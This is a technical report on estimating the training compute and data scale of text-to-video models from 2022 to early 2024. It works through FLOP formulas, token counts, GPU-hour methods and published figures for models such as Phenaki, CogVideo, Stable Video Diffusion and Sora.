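# Training compute and data scale of text-to-video models, 2022 to 2025

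## How the size of a training run is measured

Text-to-video models, such as OpenAI's Sora and Google DeepMind's Veo, generate short video clips from a written description. They learn from large collections of captioned video, and the size of a training run is usually measured by its training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations it took, in FLOP (floating-point operations). Developers rarely publish this number. More often they publish some of the quantities that determine it, such as the size of the network, the amount of video or the hours their graphics processors (GPUs) ran, and outsiders have two main ways to estimate the total from them.

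### From a clip to a sequence of tokens

A typical system has several networks. A text encoder turns the caption into numbers. An autoencoder compresses video into a much smaller representation and can decompress it. The main network is the generator. In recent systems it is usually a diffusion transformer, which learns to turn noise into images or video step by step.

Training starts from a clip, a short, usually single-shot video with a caption. The autoencoder compresses the clip, and the training software mixes random noise into the result. The generator uses the caption to help estimate how to remove the noise, and its error determines a small correction to its parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network. The cycle repeats over millions of clips. Generating a new video takes many passes through the network. *Video Killed the Energy Budget* (Delavande, Pierrard and Luccioni,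 2025) used 50 for its Wan2.1 measurements. A training example needs only one noise level at a time, so the number of generation steps does not affect the count of training compute.

The size of a training run depends partly on the number of tokens, the units a transformer processes in sequence. In a video model, each token is a small patch of compressed video. A 5-second clip of 720×1280 pixels at 24 frames per second has 120 frames. An autoencoder that compresses 4× in time reduces these to 30, or 31 in the common design that keeps the first frame separate. Compression of 8×8 in space shrinks each frame to 90×160. Cutting that into 2×2 patches gives 45×80, or 3,600 tokens per compressed frame. The clip therefore has between 108,000 and 111,600 tokens, or about 110,000. The technical report *Seaweed-7B* (2025), from the Chinese company ByteDance, also puts a clip of this size above 100,000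 tokens.

The compression factors are design choices, and an estimate of the token count needs all of them. ByteDance compared an autoencoder that compresses 16×16 in space, with no patching, against one that compresses less and is followed by 2×2 patching. Both gave the same number of tokens, but the generator learned faster and produced better final results with the first. Assuming the usual 2×2 patching on top of the first autoencoder would make the estimate four times too low.

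### Counting operations

The first method adds up the arithmetic:

C ≈ 6NT + 12LdnT

C is the training compute, N is the number of parameters in the generator, and T is the number of tokens it processes over the whole run, including repeats. L is the number of layers, d is the width of the model (how many numbers represent each token inside it), and n is the number of tokens in one clip.

The 6 in the first term comes from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020). In the forward pass, each parameter takes part in 2 operations per token, one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass, which computes how to correct each parameter, takes about twice as many, adding another 4.

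The second term is the cost of attention, the mechanism by which a transformer relates tokens to one another. In every layer, the network compares each token with all n tokens in the clip, which takes 2d operations per comparison, and then combines information from all of them, which takes another 2d per token combined. The forward pass therefore takes 4nd operations per token in each layer. Multiplying by L layers, and by 3 to include the backward pass, gives 12Ldn per token. *Towards Precise Scaling Laws for Video Diffusion Transformers* (Yin, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) gives the same attention cost for a video model. The two-term sum is a standard convention in language modelling. *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) credits it to Google's PaLM model, and *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) still uses it, leaving out the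 parameters that only look up words.

Kaplan and colleagues dropped the attention term because it is small when the model's width is well above a twelfth of the sequence length, and their sequences were mostly 1,024 tokens long. Video sequences are too long to meet that condition. The following table, calculated for this report, applies the formula to a model with the shape of Seaweed-7B (7 billion parameters, 32 layers, width 3,584), with the simplifying assumptions that every parameter acts on every token and that attention spans the whole sequence.

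| Sequence | Tokens | Parameter term, per token | Attention term, per token | Attention's share | Total for one pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short text | 1,024 | 42 billion | 1.4 billion | 3% | 4.4×10¹³ FLOP |
| 5-second clip, 256×256 | 7,900 | 42 billion | 11 billion | 21% | 4.2×10¹⁴ FLOP |
| 5-second clip, 720×1280 | 110,000 | 42 billion | 151 billion | 78% | 2.1×10¹⁶ FLOP |

Going from the small clip to the large one multiplies the tokens by 14 and the operations by about 50. Doubling the length of the large clip to 10 seconds would multiply its operations by about 3.6. Long text falls between the two clips, with the attention term accounting for 22% of the total for the 8,192-token language model in *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining*.

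The shorter and best-known formula, C ≈ 6NT, is therefore unreliable for video. The European Commission (2025) gives it for some large language models in the annex to its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, which tell developers how to estimate training compute under the EU's AI Act. A footnote there misstates the condition for using the formula, comparing a twelfth of the sequence length with the number of parameters instead of the model's width. A 7-billion-parameter video model would easily pass that test, but the formula would miss 78% of the operations in the last row of the table.

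The longer count has some experimental support, though from generation rather than training. Delavande and colleagues used an operation count of this kind to predict the running time of the 1.3-billion-parameter version of Wan2.1, then timed the model on one H100, an NVIDIA data-centre GPU. As they raised the resolution from 256×256 to 3520×1980, running time grew roughly with the square of the token count, and the predictions were off by 14% on average. When they varied the number of frames, the average error was 10.5%.

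The formula still needs adjusting for each model. In the design that Yin and colleagues studied, some parameters act only on the caption, so the first term falls from 6N to 5.25N. In a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only part of the network, N should be the number of active parameters. Some models restrict attention to windows within the clip, which shrinks the second term, perhaps greatly. Meta's *Movie Gen* (2024) uses full two-way attention and needs all of the attention computation, whereas in language models each token attends only to earlier tokens, which halves the actual computation.

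Resolution also changes during training. ByteDance spent 37.5% of its pre-training steps on still images alone, then moved through video at 256×256 and 640×480, and reached 1280×720 only for the last 12.5% of steps. Estimating total compute therefore requires applying the formula to each stage with that stage's own T and n, then adding the results. A single average clip length would give the wrong total because attention compute rises with the square of n, and the short final stage can easily use more compute than all the earlier stages combined.

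### Counting GPU time

The second method ignores the network and looks at the hardware:

C = number of GPUs × seconds × peak rate × utilisation

The peak rate is the chip's theoretical maximum number of operations per second, and utilisation is the share of that rate the run achieved. For example, a hypothetical run on 1,000 H100s for 30 days at 40% utilisation would perform 1,000 × 2,592,000 × 989×10¹² × 0.4, or about 1.0×10²⁴ operations. Based on the operation counts in the table above, that is enough for about 48 million passes over the large clip.

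An estimate of training compute that uses the H100's advertised peak rate is usually twice too high. NVIDIA's specification page lists 1,979 teraFLOP/s (trillion operations per second) for BF16, a 16-bit number format common in training, but an asterisk marks this as the rate with sparsity. The rate without sparsity is half that, as the University of Tübingen's *H100* page explains to users of its computing cluster. Sparsity is a hardware feature that doubles the rate for networks in which a regular pattern of the parameters is zero. Ordinary training is dense, which means that it uses all the parameters, so the correct figure is 989 teraFLOP/s. The specification page also lists 989, but as the sparse rate for a different number format. When NVIDIA (2022) introduced the chip, it gave preliminary rates of 1,000 and 2,000 side by side, which made the distinction clearer. *Format-Aware Fusion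 for Fast FP4 Pretraining* halves the advertised peak in the same way for NVIDIA's newer GB200 systems.

The number format also matters, because the H100's peak doubles again for 8-bit arithmetic. A developer who trains in 8 bits gets more operations out of the same GPU-hours. The European Commission and the *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, both count every operation equally, whatever its precision.

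Utilisation is usually the least certain input. ByteDance reports 38% for Seaweed-7B. *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* lists language-model runs on the older A100 chip with utilisation from 34% to 70.5%, the highest from a tuned 13-billion-parameter model on only 64 GPUs. The typical range for large runs is 30 to 50%, according to *Estimation*, the page where the research group Epoch AI explains how it fills in its database of AI models. If the true figure is in that range, a guess of 40% is off by at most a quarter, which is within the 30% error that the Commission allows. Developers often save memory by discarding intermediate results and computing them again later. By the usual convention, neither training compute nor utilisation includes this repeated work, so a utilisation figure that did include it would inflate the estimate. The estimate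 would also be too high if utilisation was measured while training ran smoothly but the GPU-hours include idle time.

Epoch AI prefers to count operations when it has the details, because the hardware method generally relies on an assumed utilisation. This preference is less obviously right for video. Epoch AI's shortcut for transformer language models multiplies six times the parameters by the number of training examples and the number of passes over them. It omits attention, so its estimate for the large clip above would be 4.6 times too low (calculated here). Epoch AI's longer procedure, which adds up the operations layer by layer, includes attention but requires the number of tokens per clip at every stage, which many developers don't report. GPU-hours on a named chip already include the time spent on attention.

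Where both kinds of detail are missing, Epoch AI uses a third method for language models. It fits curves relating benchmark scores to known training compute, then uses them to estimate a model's compute from its scores. Each entry in the database has a confidence label that represents a 90% interval. "Confident" means within a factor of 3 either way, "Likely" within a factor of 10 and "Speculative" within a factor of about 31. An estimate that lacks only the utilisation is normally labelled Confident. An estimate based on plausible ranges for unreported hardware and training time, as with OpenAI's GPT-4, is labelled Speculative.

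### Units of data

The first formula uses T, the number of tokens processed. Developers seldom give this number directly and instead describe their data in several other units.

| Unit | What it counts | What a conversion to tokens processed still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Raw hours | Footage before cutting and filtering | Share kept, frame rate, resolution, compression, repeats |
| Clips | Short pieces after cutting, usually after filtering | Length, frame rate, resolution, compression, repeats |
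| Image-text pairs | Still images with captions | Resolution, compression, repeats |
| Tokens | Patches of compressed video or images | Whether the figure includes repeats |
| Samples seen | Training examples processed, repeats included | Length and resolution at each stage |

These units give very different figures. ByteDance describes its training set as on the order of 100 million clips of about 8 seconds each. Exactly 100 million such clips would total about 220,000 hours. The company's processing system handles more than 500,000 hours of video a day. A developer that reported the footage it scanned would therefore appear to have far more data than one that reported the clips it kept, even if both had trained on the same set.

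The number of tokens per clip also varies. With the compression described earlier, an 8-second clip at 24 frames per second is about 12,500 tokens at 256×256 and about 176,000 at 720×1280. A still image is 256 tokens at the smaller size and 3,600 at the larger. In the experiments of Yin and colleagues, one sample was 17 frames at 256×256. Their fitted constants imply that this was 1,280 tokens, less than an eightieth of the 5-second clip worked out above. A single total that counts image-text pairs and video clips as equivalent examples is therefore almost no help in estimating compute.

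The number of samples seen can differ from the size of the dataset because training can go over the same material many times. One language model in the European Commission's worked examples was trained on a dataset of 61 billion tokens 164 times, processing about 10 trillion tokens in total. Repeating the data increases the compute without adding variety to what the model sees.

Even the number of tokens processed is a poor way to compare video with text training. In the hypothetical run of 1.0×10²⁴ FLOP, a 7-billion-parameter model would process about 24 trillion tokens of short text but only about 5 trillion tokens of the large clip.

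### What the total includes

A published figure normally describes the final run, which produced the released model, but development as a whole uses more compute. ByteDance mentions that it trained other versions of Seaweed-7B with similar sizes and GPU resources, which let it compare designs. The Frontier Model Forum leaves discarded versions out of training compute, and the Commission leaves out work that improved the model "only through lessons learnt by humans". These rules make sense for measuring what went into one model, but they make training compute a poor guide to the total a company used in development. Nobody seems to have estimated the difference for video. For language models, Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 training innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimated the compute used to develop each.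 Among those that took significant resources, the compute required doubled every year.

A compute total also depends on whether it includes the networks around the generator. The text encoder is often an existing language model. The autoencoder has its own training run, and some systems add an upscaler, which enlarges the generator's output. The Frontier Model Forum would count separately trained networks as separate models unless the developer also trained them together. Epoch AI includes pretrained models that serve as components. The Commission's broadest definition, which applies when a developer checks whether its model poses systemic risk, also counts the compute used to generate non-public synthetic data. That would arguably include the captions, which ByteDance generated for its entire training set with a 7-billion-parameter language model. Unless stated otherwise, the parameter and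 compute figures given here for video models are for the main generator. If a generator starts from the weights of an earlier image model, as it did for Yin and colleagues, the total should also include the compute used to train that earlier model, if known.

In this report, "frontier" means the most capable systems of their time, whether or not their size is public. Policy writers often define frontier models by compute. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025), for example, counts the models above thresholds such as 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP. The AI Act uses 10²⁵ only as a presumption, and its underlying test is whether a model matches the capabilities of the most advanced ones, as quoted in *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on General-Purpose AI Obligations* by the law firm Paul, Weiss. A compute definition would not work for video, because the developers of several leading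 systems have not published their scale.

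## The first text-to-video models, 2022 and 2023

A few groups could already generate short videos from text before 2022. In November 2021, Microsoft Research Asia and Peking University introduced NÜWA, a transformer with 870 million parameters that generated both images and videos (Wu, Liang et al., 2021). They trained it for two weeks on 64 A100s, using 2.9 million image-text pairs and 241,000 text-video pairs. The model also learned to predict frames without text from another 727,000 videos.

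Epoch AI estimates NÜWA's training compute at 7.2×10²¹ FLOP. Training ran on 64 A100 GPUs for 14 days, or 21,504 GPU-hours. At the A100's dense 16-bit peak of 312 teraFLOP/s, that gives the same figure if utilisation was 30% (calculated here). The paper also reports 50 million steps of 128 examples each, or 6.4 billion examples. If all of them were 10-frame videos of 4,410 tokens, the 6NT formula would give about 1.5×10²³ FLOP, six times what the GPUs could have done in that time at their peak rate. Either nearly all the examples were still images, at 441 tokens each, or the step count means something else. GPU time is therefore the safer basis for an estimate.

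### Why captioned video was scarce

Developers of image generators could get free captions from alt text, the short descriptions that web pages often attach to pictures, and researchers had collected billions of these image-text pairs. Singer, Polyak and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *Make-A-Video* that a text-video dataset of similar size would be hard to collect. People seldom write down what happens in a video from moment to moment, and the speech in a video often has little to do with what is on screen.

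*CogVideo* (Hong, Ding and colleagues, 2022) reports that the largest annotated text-video dataset, VATEX, had only 41,250 videos. NÜWA's 241,000 text-video pairs came from VATEX, so many of them must have been different captions for the same videos. Larger collections, such as the narrated videos of HowTo100M, matched clips with text only loosely related to them. Hong and colleagues also noticed that a caption that fits a whole video may not fit the clips cut from it. If a video captioned "drinking" is cut into four clips, one may show a hand holding a glass and another a hand putting it down, yet all four keep the caption.

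Two public datasets eased the shortage. WebVid-10M supplied stock footage with written descriptions. Blattmann, Dockhorn and colleagues (2023) list it in *Stable Video Diffusion* at 10.7 million clips averaging 18 seconds, or about 52,000 hours, and criticize it for being too small and having watermarked videos. HD-VILA-100M supplied about 100 million high-resolution clips with transcribed speech as their text. These came from only 3.1 million longer videos, about 32 clips from each, so the clip count overstates the variety. Singer and colleagues used a subset of about 10 million clips, taking three at random from each video, and ignored the transcripts.

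Other developers assembled private collections. Hong and colleagues had 5.4 million captioned videos by their own count, though the Make-A-Video paper gives the figure as 10 million. Two Google teams had about 14 million and 15 million text-video pairs. All these collections were far smaller than the image datasets of the time, and the main models of 2022 all used images to make up the difference.

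### Borrowing from image models

Tsinghua University and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence released CogVideo in May 2022. Hong and colleagues built it on CogView2, a pretrained image generator. They froze CogView2's 6 billion parameters and trained only what they added, a second attention channel in each layer that could relate one frame to another.

CogVideo's published total of 9.4 billion parameters covers two models. One generates five key frames from the text, and the other fills in frames between them. Each has 7.7 billion parameters, including 6 billion frozen ones that are shared by both models and counted only once in the total. No training step involved more than 7.7 billion parameters.

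To test how much the image model helped, Hong and colleagues trained three versions for 11,000 steps each on Kinetics-600, a collection of human action videos. They scored them by Fréchet video distance (FVD), which measures how far generated videos differ statistically from real ones, so lower is better. The version with random starting weights scored 166. Starting from CogView2 lowered the score to 125, and adding the main video training lowered it to 108. On this one test, the image training brought more than twice the improvement of the main video training.

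Meta's Make-A-Video, from September 2022, was trained without captioned video. Singer and colleagues first trained an image generator on 2.3 billion English image-text pairs, then inserted layers that pass information between frames. They initialised these layers to have no effect, so the network at first produced 16 unrelated pictures that each matched the prompt. Training on uncaptioned clips from WebVid-10M and HD-VILA-100M taught it to produce continuous motion instead. Unlike the CogVideo team, they also continued to train the layers inherited from the image generator.

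Raters preferred Make-A-Video to the English version of CogVideo 77% of the time for quality and 71% for faithfulness to the text, across 300 prompts. Since Meta published no parameter count, the comparison cannot separate the effect of the method from the effect of size. Singer and colleagues acknowledge that a model trained this way cannot learn which words describe a hand waving from left to right and which describe one waving from right to left, because still images do not show the direction of motion and the training videos have no captions.

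Google's two models of October 2022 trained on images and video together. *Video Diffusion Models* (2022), which described an earlier Google model, had shown that this helped with diffusion. In *Imagen Video* (2022), Ho, Chan and colleagues used 14 million video-text pairs, 60 million image-text pairs and the public LAION-400M image dataset. They treated each image as a one-frame video and switched off the connections between frames while training on it. The model learned styles such as watercolour from still images and could animate them, although its natural video footage contained few examples of such styles.

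Imagen Video's 11.6 billion parameters are divided among seven diffusion networks that work in sequence. The first, or base, network generates a very small video, and the other six add frames or enlarge the picture. The total excludes the text encoder. Ho and colleagues tested base networks of 500 million, 1.6 billion and 5.6 billion parameters. Comparisons with later single-generator models should use the base network's size rather than the total.

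The second Google model, Phenaki, had 1.8 billion parameters and was trained on about 15 million text-video pairs and 450 million image-text pairs (Villegas, Moraldo and colleagues, 2022). Adding images to the training mix made the model worse at video but better at still pictures. Its FVD, a measure of video quality, worsened from 169 with no images to 198 with 20% images and 240 with 50%. Across the same three mixes, FID, the equivalent score for images, improved from 54 to 29 and then slipped slightly to 31. A 20% share of images was therefore enough to get nearly all the benefit for still pictures, and the main Phenaki model used that share.

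Published figures cover different things depending on whether a model was trained jointly on images and videos or built from an existing image model. With joint training, the dataset description includes the images, and the same training run covers them. When a developer starts from an existing image model, the parameter count normally includes that model, but the data and compute figures usually leave out its training. CogVideo's 5.4 million videos, for example, were not used to train the 6 billion parameters it inherited.

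### Working out Phenaki's training compute

Phenaki is the best candidate for a full estimate because it is a transformer, its developers trained the generator from scratch, and the paper gives the number of training steps, the data mixture and the network's shape. The calculations below are this report's own.

The main model trained for 1 million steps with 512 examples in each, which makes 512 million samples seen. Video supplied 80% of these, or about 410 million, and images supplied the other 102 million. A video was 11 frames of 128×128 pixels, lasting 1.4 seconds, and became 1,536 tokens. An image became 256. Together they come to:

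T = 410 million × 1,536 + 102 million × 256 ≈ 6.6×10¹¹ tokens

The parameter term is 6 × 1.8×10⁹ × 6.6×10¹¹, or about 7.1×10²¹ FLOP. With 24 layers, a width of 2,048 and 1,536 tokens per clip, attention adds 12 × 24 × 2,048 × 1,536, or about 0.9 billion operations per video token. This adds about 0.6×10²¹ FLOP over the whole run, for a total of about 7.7×10²¹ FLOP.

Two details could change this figure, though not its order of magnitude. The training software may have padded every image to the full length of a video, which would raise the total to 9.2×10²¹. The shape of the network also implies that about a tenth of the parameters act only on the caption, and leaving them out would lower the total to about 7×10²¹.

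Villegas and colleagues also report that the run took less than 5 days, but do not name the chips. To complete the estimated compute in that time, the hardware must have sustained at least 1.8×10¹⁶ operations per second, about what 140 A100s would deliver at 40% utilisation. A Google research project in 2022 could plausibly have used that much hardware, so the timing is consistent with the estimate.

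During training, Phenaki went through its 15 million videos about 27 times. LAION-400M supplied a tenth of the samples, or 51 million, so the run used at most about an eighth of that dataset. A compute estimate that assumes one full pass over the "450 million image-text pairs" would include more than four times as many image samples as the run used.

CogVideo's training took an estimated 5.0×10²¹ FLOP, based on figures in its paper. Its two models trained for a combined 169,500 steps, with 416 examples per step and 2,065 tokens per example, for a total of 1.46×10¹¹ tokens. Applying 6NT to 7.7 billion parameters gives 6.7×10²¹ FLOP, which is too high because some layers were frozen. The backward pass carries the error through frozen layers but doesn't compute weight updates for them, so each frozen parameter requires about 4 operations per token instead of 6. Full attention would add less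 than 10% for each of the two channels, and CogVideo's restricted attention adds less than that.

This total covers only the video stage, and CogView2's training could easily exceed it. A 6-billion-parameter image model would use 5.0×10²¹ FLOP after about 300 million training examples, if each had one 400-token frame and a 64-token caption. That is an ordinary amount of training for an image model. Make-A-Video's image dataset was more than seven times as large.

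The training compute estimates for NÜWA, CogVideo and Phenaki are close, at 7.2, 5.0 and 7.7×10²¹ FLOP, even though their parameter counts range from 0.87 to 9.4 billion. CogVideo had the largest network of the three but processed less than a quarter as many tokens as Phenaki. Ranking these models by parameter count would therefore misrepresent the resources used to train them.

No comparable estimate is possible for the other two models of 2022. The Make-A-Video paper gives no parameter count, number of steps or hardware. The Imagen Video paper gives parameters and data but no batch size, total steps or hardware for its seven networks. Both models also use U-Nets, an older design to which the 6NT formula does not directly apply, as explained below.

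### 2023: released image models and filtered video

Stable Diffusion's developers made its weights public in 2022, so video researchers could build on an image model without paying to train it. Blattmann, Rombach and colleagues (2023) turned it into a video generator called Video LDM in *Align your Latents*. They froze the image layers and trained only new layers, placed between them to align the frames. This let them use a relatively small set of captioned videos. The new layers also worked when the researchers moved them into versions of Stable Diffusion trained to depict a particular subject.

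Several of the same people then worked on Stable Video Diffusion, which Stability AI released in November 2023. It used the Video LDM architecture and started from Stable Diffusion 2.1, but this time the team trained the whole network. Its main contribution was to compare different training data while keeping the architecture fixed. Researchers had previously experimented mostly with the arrangement of layers and paid little attention to the choice of training videos.

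Blattmann, Dockhorn and colleagues used software to find the cuts in long videos. The software detected many unmarked cuts, which increased the number of clips about fourfold. The clips lacked descriptions, so the team generated them with three models. One described the middle frame of each clip, a second described the clip as a video, and a language model combined the two descriptions. The resulting dataset had 577 million captioned clips totaling 212 years of video, more than 50 times as many clips as WebVid-10M.

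Much of this material was poor. Some clips barely moved, some were full of written text, and others were unattractive or did not match their captions. The team scored every clip on each of these properties. To choose the cutoffs, they took a random sample of 9.8 million clips and removed the worst 12.5%, 25% or 50% by one score at a time. They then trained a model on each reduced set and asked people which model's videos they preferred. Applying the thresholds behind the preferred videos to the full collection left 152 million clips, or 26% of the original number. These clips total about 444,000 hours (51 years), roughly twice the footage that ByteDance kept for Seaweed-7B in 2025.

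To test all the filters together, the team applied them to the sample of 9.8 million clips, which left 2.3 million, and trained the same model on both versions with the same schedule. Raters preferred the model trained on the smaller, filtered set, both for visual quality and for how well the video matched the prompt. They also preferred it to models trained on WebVid-10M and on 10 million clips selected from InternVid, another public dataset, although each of these datasets was about four times as large as the filtered set.

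This first result is weaker than it looks, because the team had chosen the thresholds on the same sample and by the same kind of vote. A larger comparison, with 50 million clips in each set, is more convincing, and raters again preferred the model trained on curated data. Quantity also mattered, since 50 million curated clips produced a better model than 2.3 million did over the same number of steps.

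The team also tested whether the advantage of curated data remained after the final stage of training, which used 250,000 high-quality clips at higher resolution. After 50,000 steps, the model pretrained on curated video still ranked above the one pretrained on uncurated video. A model that went straight from images to the final stage ranked lowest.

These experiments mean that two models with the same architecture, compute and number of clips can differ in quality solely because their clips were filtered differently.

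Meta took another route to better results with Emu Video, also from late 2023, which generates a still image from the text and then animates it. In tests by Girdhar and colleagues, human raters preferred its quality to that of Imagen Video 81% of the time and to that of Make-A-Video, which Meta had released 14 months earlier, 96% of the time.

### Compression in time

Most early systems, including NÜWA, CogVideo and Video LDM, compressed video one frame at a time with an autoencoder made for images. This wastes tokens because neighbouring frames are usually almost identical, so the network processes the same background repeatedly.

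Phenaki's autoencoder compressed video in time as well as space. It encoded the first frame alone and the rest in pairs, cutting each pair into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels that spanned both frames. Villegas and colleagues compared it with frame-by-frame autoencoders on a collection of short videos. It needed 1,536 tokens for 11 frames, compared with 2,560 for 10 frames with the frame-by-frame autoencoders. Individual frames were slightly worse than with the best alternative, but the motion was much more faithful, with an FVD of 66 against 167.

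A 40% cut in tokens reduces the parameter term by 40% and the attention term by 64%, since attention grows with the square of the sequence length. The reduction in total compute is greater for longer and higher-resolution video. The 5-second, 720×1280-pixel clip from the previous section is 108,000 tokens with 4× compression in time and would be 432,000 without it. One training pass over the longer sequence would take about 13 times as many operations for the 7-billion-parameter model in that section (calculated here).

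Encoding the first frame on its own also let the same network train on both still images and videos, because an image could be treated as a one-frame video.

Compressing video in time was harder when developers reused an existing image model. Stable Diffusion's generator was trained on the output of one particular image encoder, so Blattmann, Rombach and colleagues left that encoder unchanged. They retrained only the decoder, to reduce the flicker that appeared when it reconstructed frames separately. A developer who wanted a shorter representation of video had to retrain the generator to use it, and so lost some of the compute saved by reusing the image model.

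Until compression improved, developers kept sequences short by dividing the work among several networks. Imagen Video's base network produced only 16 frames of 40×24 pixels. Six more networks turned these into 128 frames of 1280×768, with 8,192 times as many pixels in total. Make-A-Video began with 16 frames of 64×64. Developers could train each network separately but had to build and run several, and the later networks could only add detail to motion that the first had already determined.

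### From U-Nets to transformers

The diffusion models among these systems were mostly U-Nets, a design that had worked very well for images. A U-Net shrinks its input through a series of layers to capture the overall content, then enlarges it again (see the survey *Bridging Text and Video Generation*, Kumar, Bhandari and Maragatham, 2025). Connections between the two halves carry fine detail across. Most of the layers are convolutions, which combine each point with its immediate neighbours.

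To handle video, developers added layers that work along the time axis. Attention over the whole clip at once needed so much memory that Singer and colleagues called it "outright infeasible." They split it into one step within each frame and another between frames, where each position exchanged information only with the same position at other times. In a hypothetical clip of 16 frames with 1,024 positions each, full attention compares each position with all 16,384, while the split version makes 1,040 comparisons per position. However, the split version does not directly connect an object moving across the picture to its earlier positions.

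The earlier models NÜWA, CogVideo and Phenaki were transformers that predicted video as a sequence of symbols from a fixed vocabulary, much as a language model predicts words. At the end of 2023, video models began to use transformers inside diffusion models. W.A.L.T, from researchers at Google, Stanford and elsewhere, combined this with an autoencoder that compressed video in time, and limited attention to windows to save computation. OpenAI's Sora, which appeared in February 2024, also used a diffusion transformer.

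Google was still pursuing other designs. VideoPoet, from December 2023, was a large language model that generated video tokens. Lumiere, from January 2024, kept the U-Net but made it shrink the video in time as well as space, so one network could generate a whole clip without a separate step to fill in frames.

Ho and colleagues found clear gains as Imagen Video's base U-Net grew from 500 million to 5.6 billion parameters, whereas earlier work on image U-Nets had found little benefit from growth. The transformer's advantages for larger runs were more practical. It repeats one kind of layer many times, so developers can enlarge it by adding layers or making them wider, and they can spread it over many chips using methods developed for language models. It also accepts sequences of any length, which makes it easier to mix images with clips of different shapes and durations. Full attention across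 space and time still required a lot of compute, but compressing the video in time made it feasible.

The change also made it easier for outsiders to estimate the compute used in training runs. In a U-Net, the compute each parameter requires depends on its layer, because layers near the input and output process far more positions than those in the middle, so an estimate needs the details of every level. In a transformer, nearly every parameter acts on every token, so the two-term formula applies.

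The table gives the scale figures for the period. A dash means the text above gives no figure. The compute figures, except NÜWA's, are this report's own calculations.

| Model | Date | Parameters | Video data | Image data | Hardware | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NÜWA | Nov 2021 | 0.87B | 241,000 text-video pairs and 727,000 videos used without text | 2.9M pairs | 64 A100s for two weeks | 7.2×10²¹ FLOP (Epoch AI) |
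| CogVideo | May 2022 | 9.4B in two models, 6B of them inherited | 5.4M captioned videos | Inherited from CogView2 | Not named | 5.0×10²¹ FLOP, video stage only |
| Make-A-Video | Sep 2022 | Not published | WebVid-10M and about 10M clips from HD-VILA-100M, without text | 2.3B pairs | Not published | Too little detail |
| Imagen Video | Oct 2022 | 11.6B in seven networks | 14M pairs | About 460M pairs | Not published | Too little detail |
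| Phenaki | Oct 2022 | 1.8B | About 15M pairs | About 450M pairs | Under 5 days, chips not named | 7.7×10²¹ FLOP |
| Video LDM | Apr 2023 | – | WebVid-10M | Inherited from Stable Diffusion | – | – |
| Stable Video Diffusion | Nov 2023 | – | 152M clips, filtered from 577M | Inherited from Stable Diffusion 2.1 | – | – |

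## Sora and the first outside estimates, early 2024

OpenAI presented Sora on February 15, 2024, with generated videos up to a minute long and resolutions up to 1920×1080. Its technical report, *Video generation models as world simulators* (2024), outlines the method but omits nearly everything needed to calculate the training compute. Within weeks, the investment firm Factorial Funds produced an estimate.

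### What OpenAI disclosed

Sora is a diffusion transformer that works on patches of video compressed in space and time. OpenAI trained it on images and videos together at their original length, resolution and aspect ratio, whereas earlier developers had typically cropped or trimmed everything to a standard size. OpenAI also trained a captioning model and used it to write detailed descriptions of every video in the training set, avoiding the shortage of captions that had constrained the models of 2022.

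OpenAI's Sora report explicitly excludes "model and implementation details". OpenAI did not disclose the number of parameters, GPUs, training steps or videos, and did not name the sources of its videos. The report's only mention of "internet-scale data" refers to language models.

OpenAI did not disclose the compression ratio either, so nobody outside the company can work out how many tokens a clip contained. The survey *Is Sora a World Simulator?* (2024) could only narrow the autoencoder down to two types, and it warned that its whole analysis might differ from the real system. With the common compression factors described earlier, a 5-second clip at 256×256 is about 7,900 tokens, and a one-minute clip at 1920×1080 and 24 frames per second is about 2.9 million (calculated here). Sora's training clips could have been anywhere between these sizes.

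### Three samples and no absolute figure

The only information OpenAI disclosed about compute was a comparison of samples generated from the same prompt and the same random starting noise after a base amount of training compute, 4 times that amount and 32 times that amount. Quality improved markedly at each step. The 32-times label may have changed after publication, because the narrator of *Sora - Full Analysis*, a video commentary made within a day of the report, read it as 16 times.

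Because OpenAI held the prompt and noise fixed, the differences between the samples probably came from the additional training. The comparison is therefore reasonable evidence that this design kept improving over a 32-fold increase in compute. OpenAI gave no quality scores for the samples, so the comparison does not establish a scaling law. OpenAI described the samples as showing progress during training, which suggests snapshots of a single run, but it did not rule out models of different sizes.

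The labels give only ratios, so they are consistent with any amount of base compute. If the base sample took 10²² FLOP of training, slightly more than the estimate for Google's Phenaki, the highest-compute sample took 3.2×10²³; if the base took 10²⁴, the highest took 3.2×10²⁵. OpenAI also did not say whether the highest-compute sample came from the finished Sora. A single absolute number, such as the GPU-hours behind the base sample, would have been enough to work out the training compute for all three samples.

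Better evidence on scaling was already available for still images. Peebles and Xie (2022) introduced the diffusion transformer, or DiT, in *Scalable Diffusion Models with Transformers* and trained 12 versions with different network sizes and patch sizes. Image quality correlated more strongly with the number of operations in one pass through the network than with the parameter count. Smaller patches, for example, improved the images by giving the network more tokens to process, while barely changing the parameter count. Extra computation at generation time did not make up for a smaller network. A smaller model using 1,000 steps per image scored worse than the largest model using 128 steps, even though the smaller model used five times as much computation.

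### How Factorial Funds reached its estimate

Peebles later joined OpenAI and became one of Sora's lead authors, so the DiT paper was a sensible starting point for outside estimates. Factorial Funds' *Under The Hood*, circulating by early April 2024, scales up the compute of the largest DiT model in three steps. The firm warned that its figures were highly uncertain.

| Step | Assumption | Effect on compute |
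|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Largest DiT model, 675 million parameters, trained on 768 million image examples including repeats | 10²¹ FLOP |
| Model size | Sora has 20 billion parameters | ×30 |
| Video | Half the examples are one-minute videos, each equivalent to 180 images | ×90 |
| Amount of training | 4 to 10 times as many examples as DiT | ×4 or ×10 |
| Total | | 1.1×10²⁵ or 2.7×10²⁵ FLOP |

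A minute of video at 24 frames per second has 1,440 frames, and dividing by 8 for compression in time gives the figure of 180. Factorial Funds took the 8 from the DiT paper, but there it is the factor by which the autoencoder shrinks each side of a still image. Video autoencoders often compress by less than 8 in time. The one in Open-Sora 1.2, an open-source model from 2024, compresses by 4, which would give 360 compressed frames.

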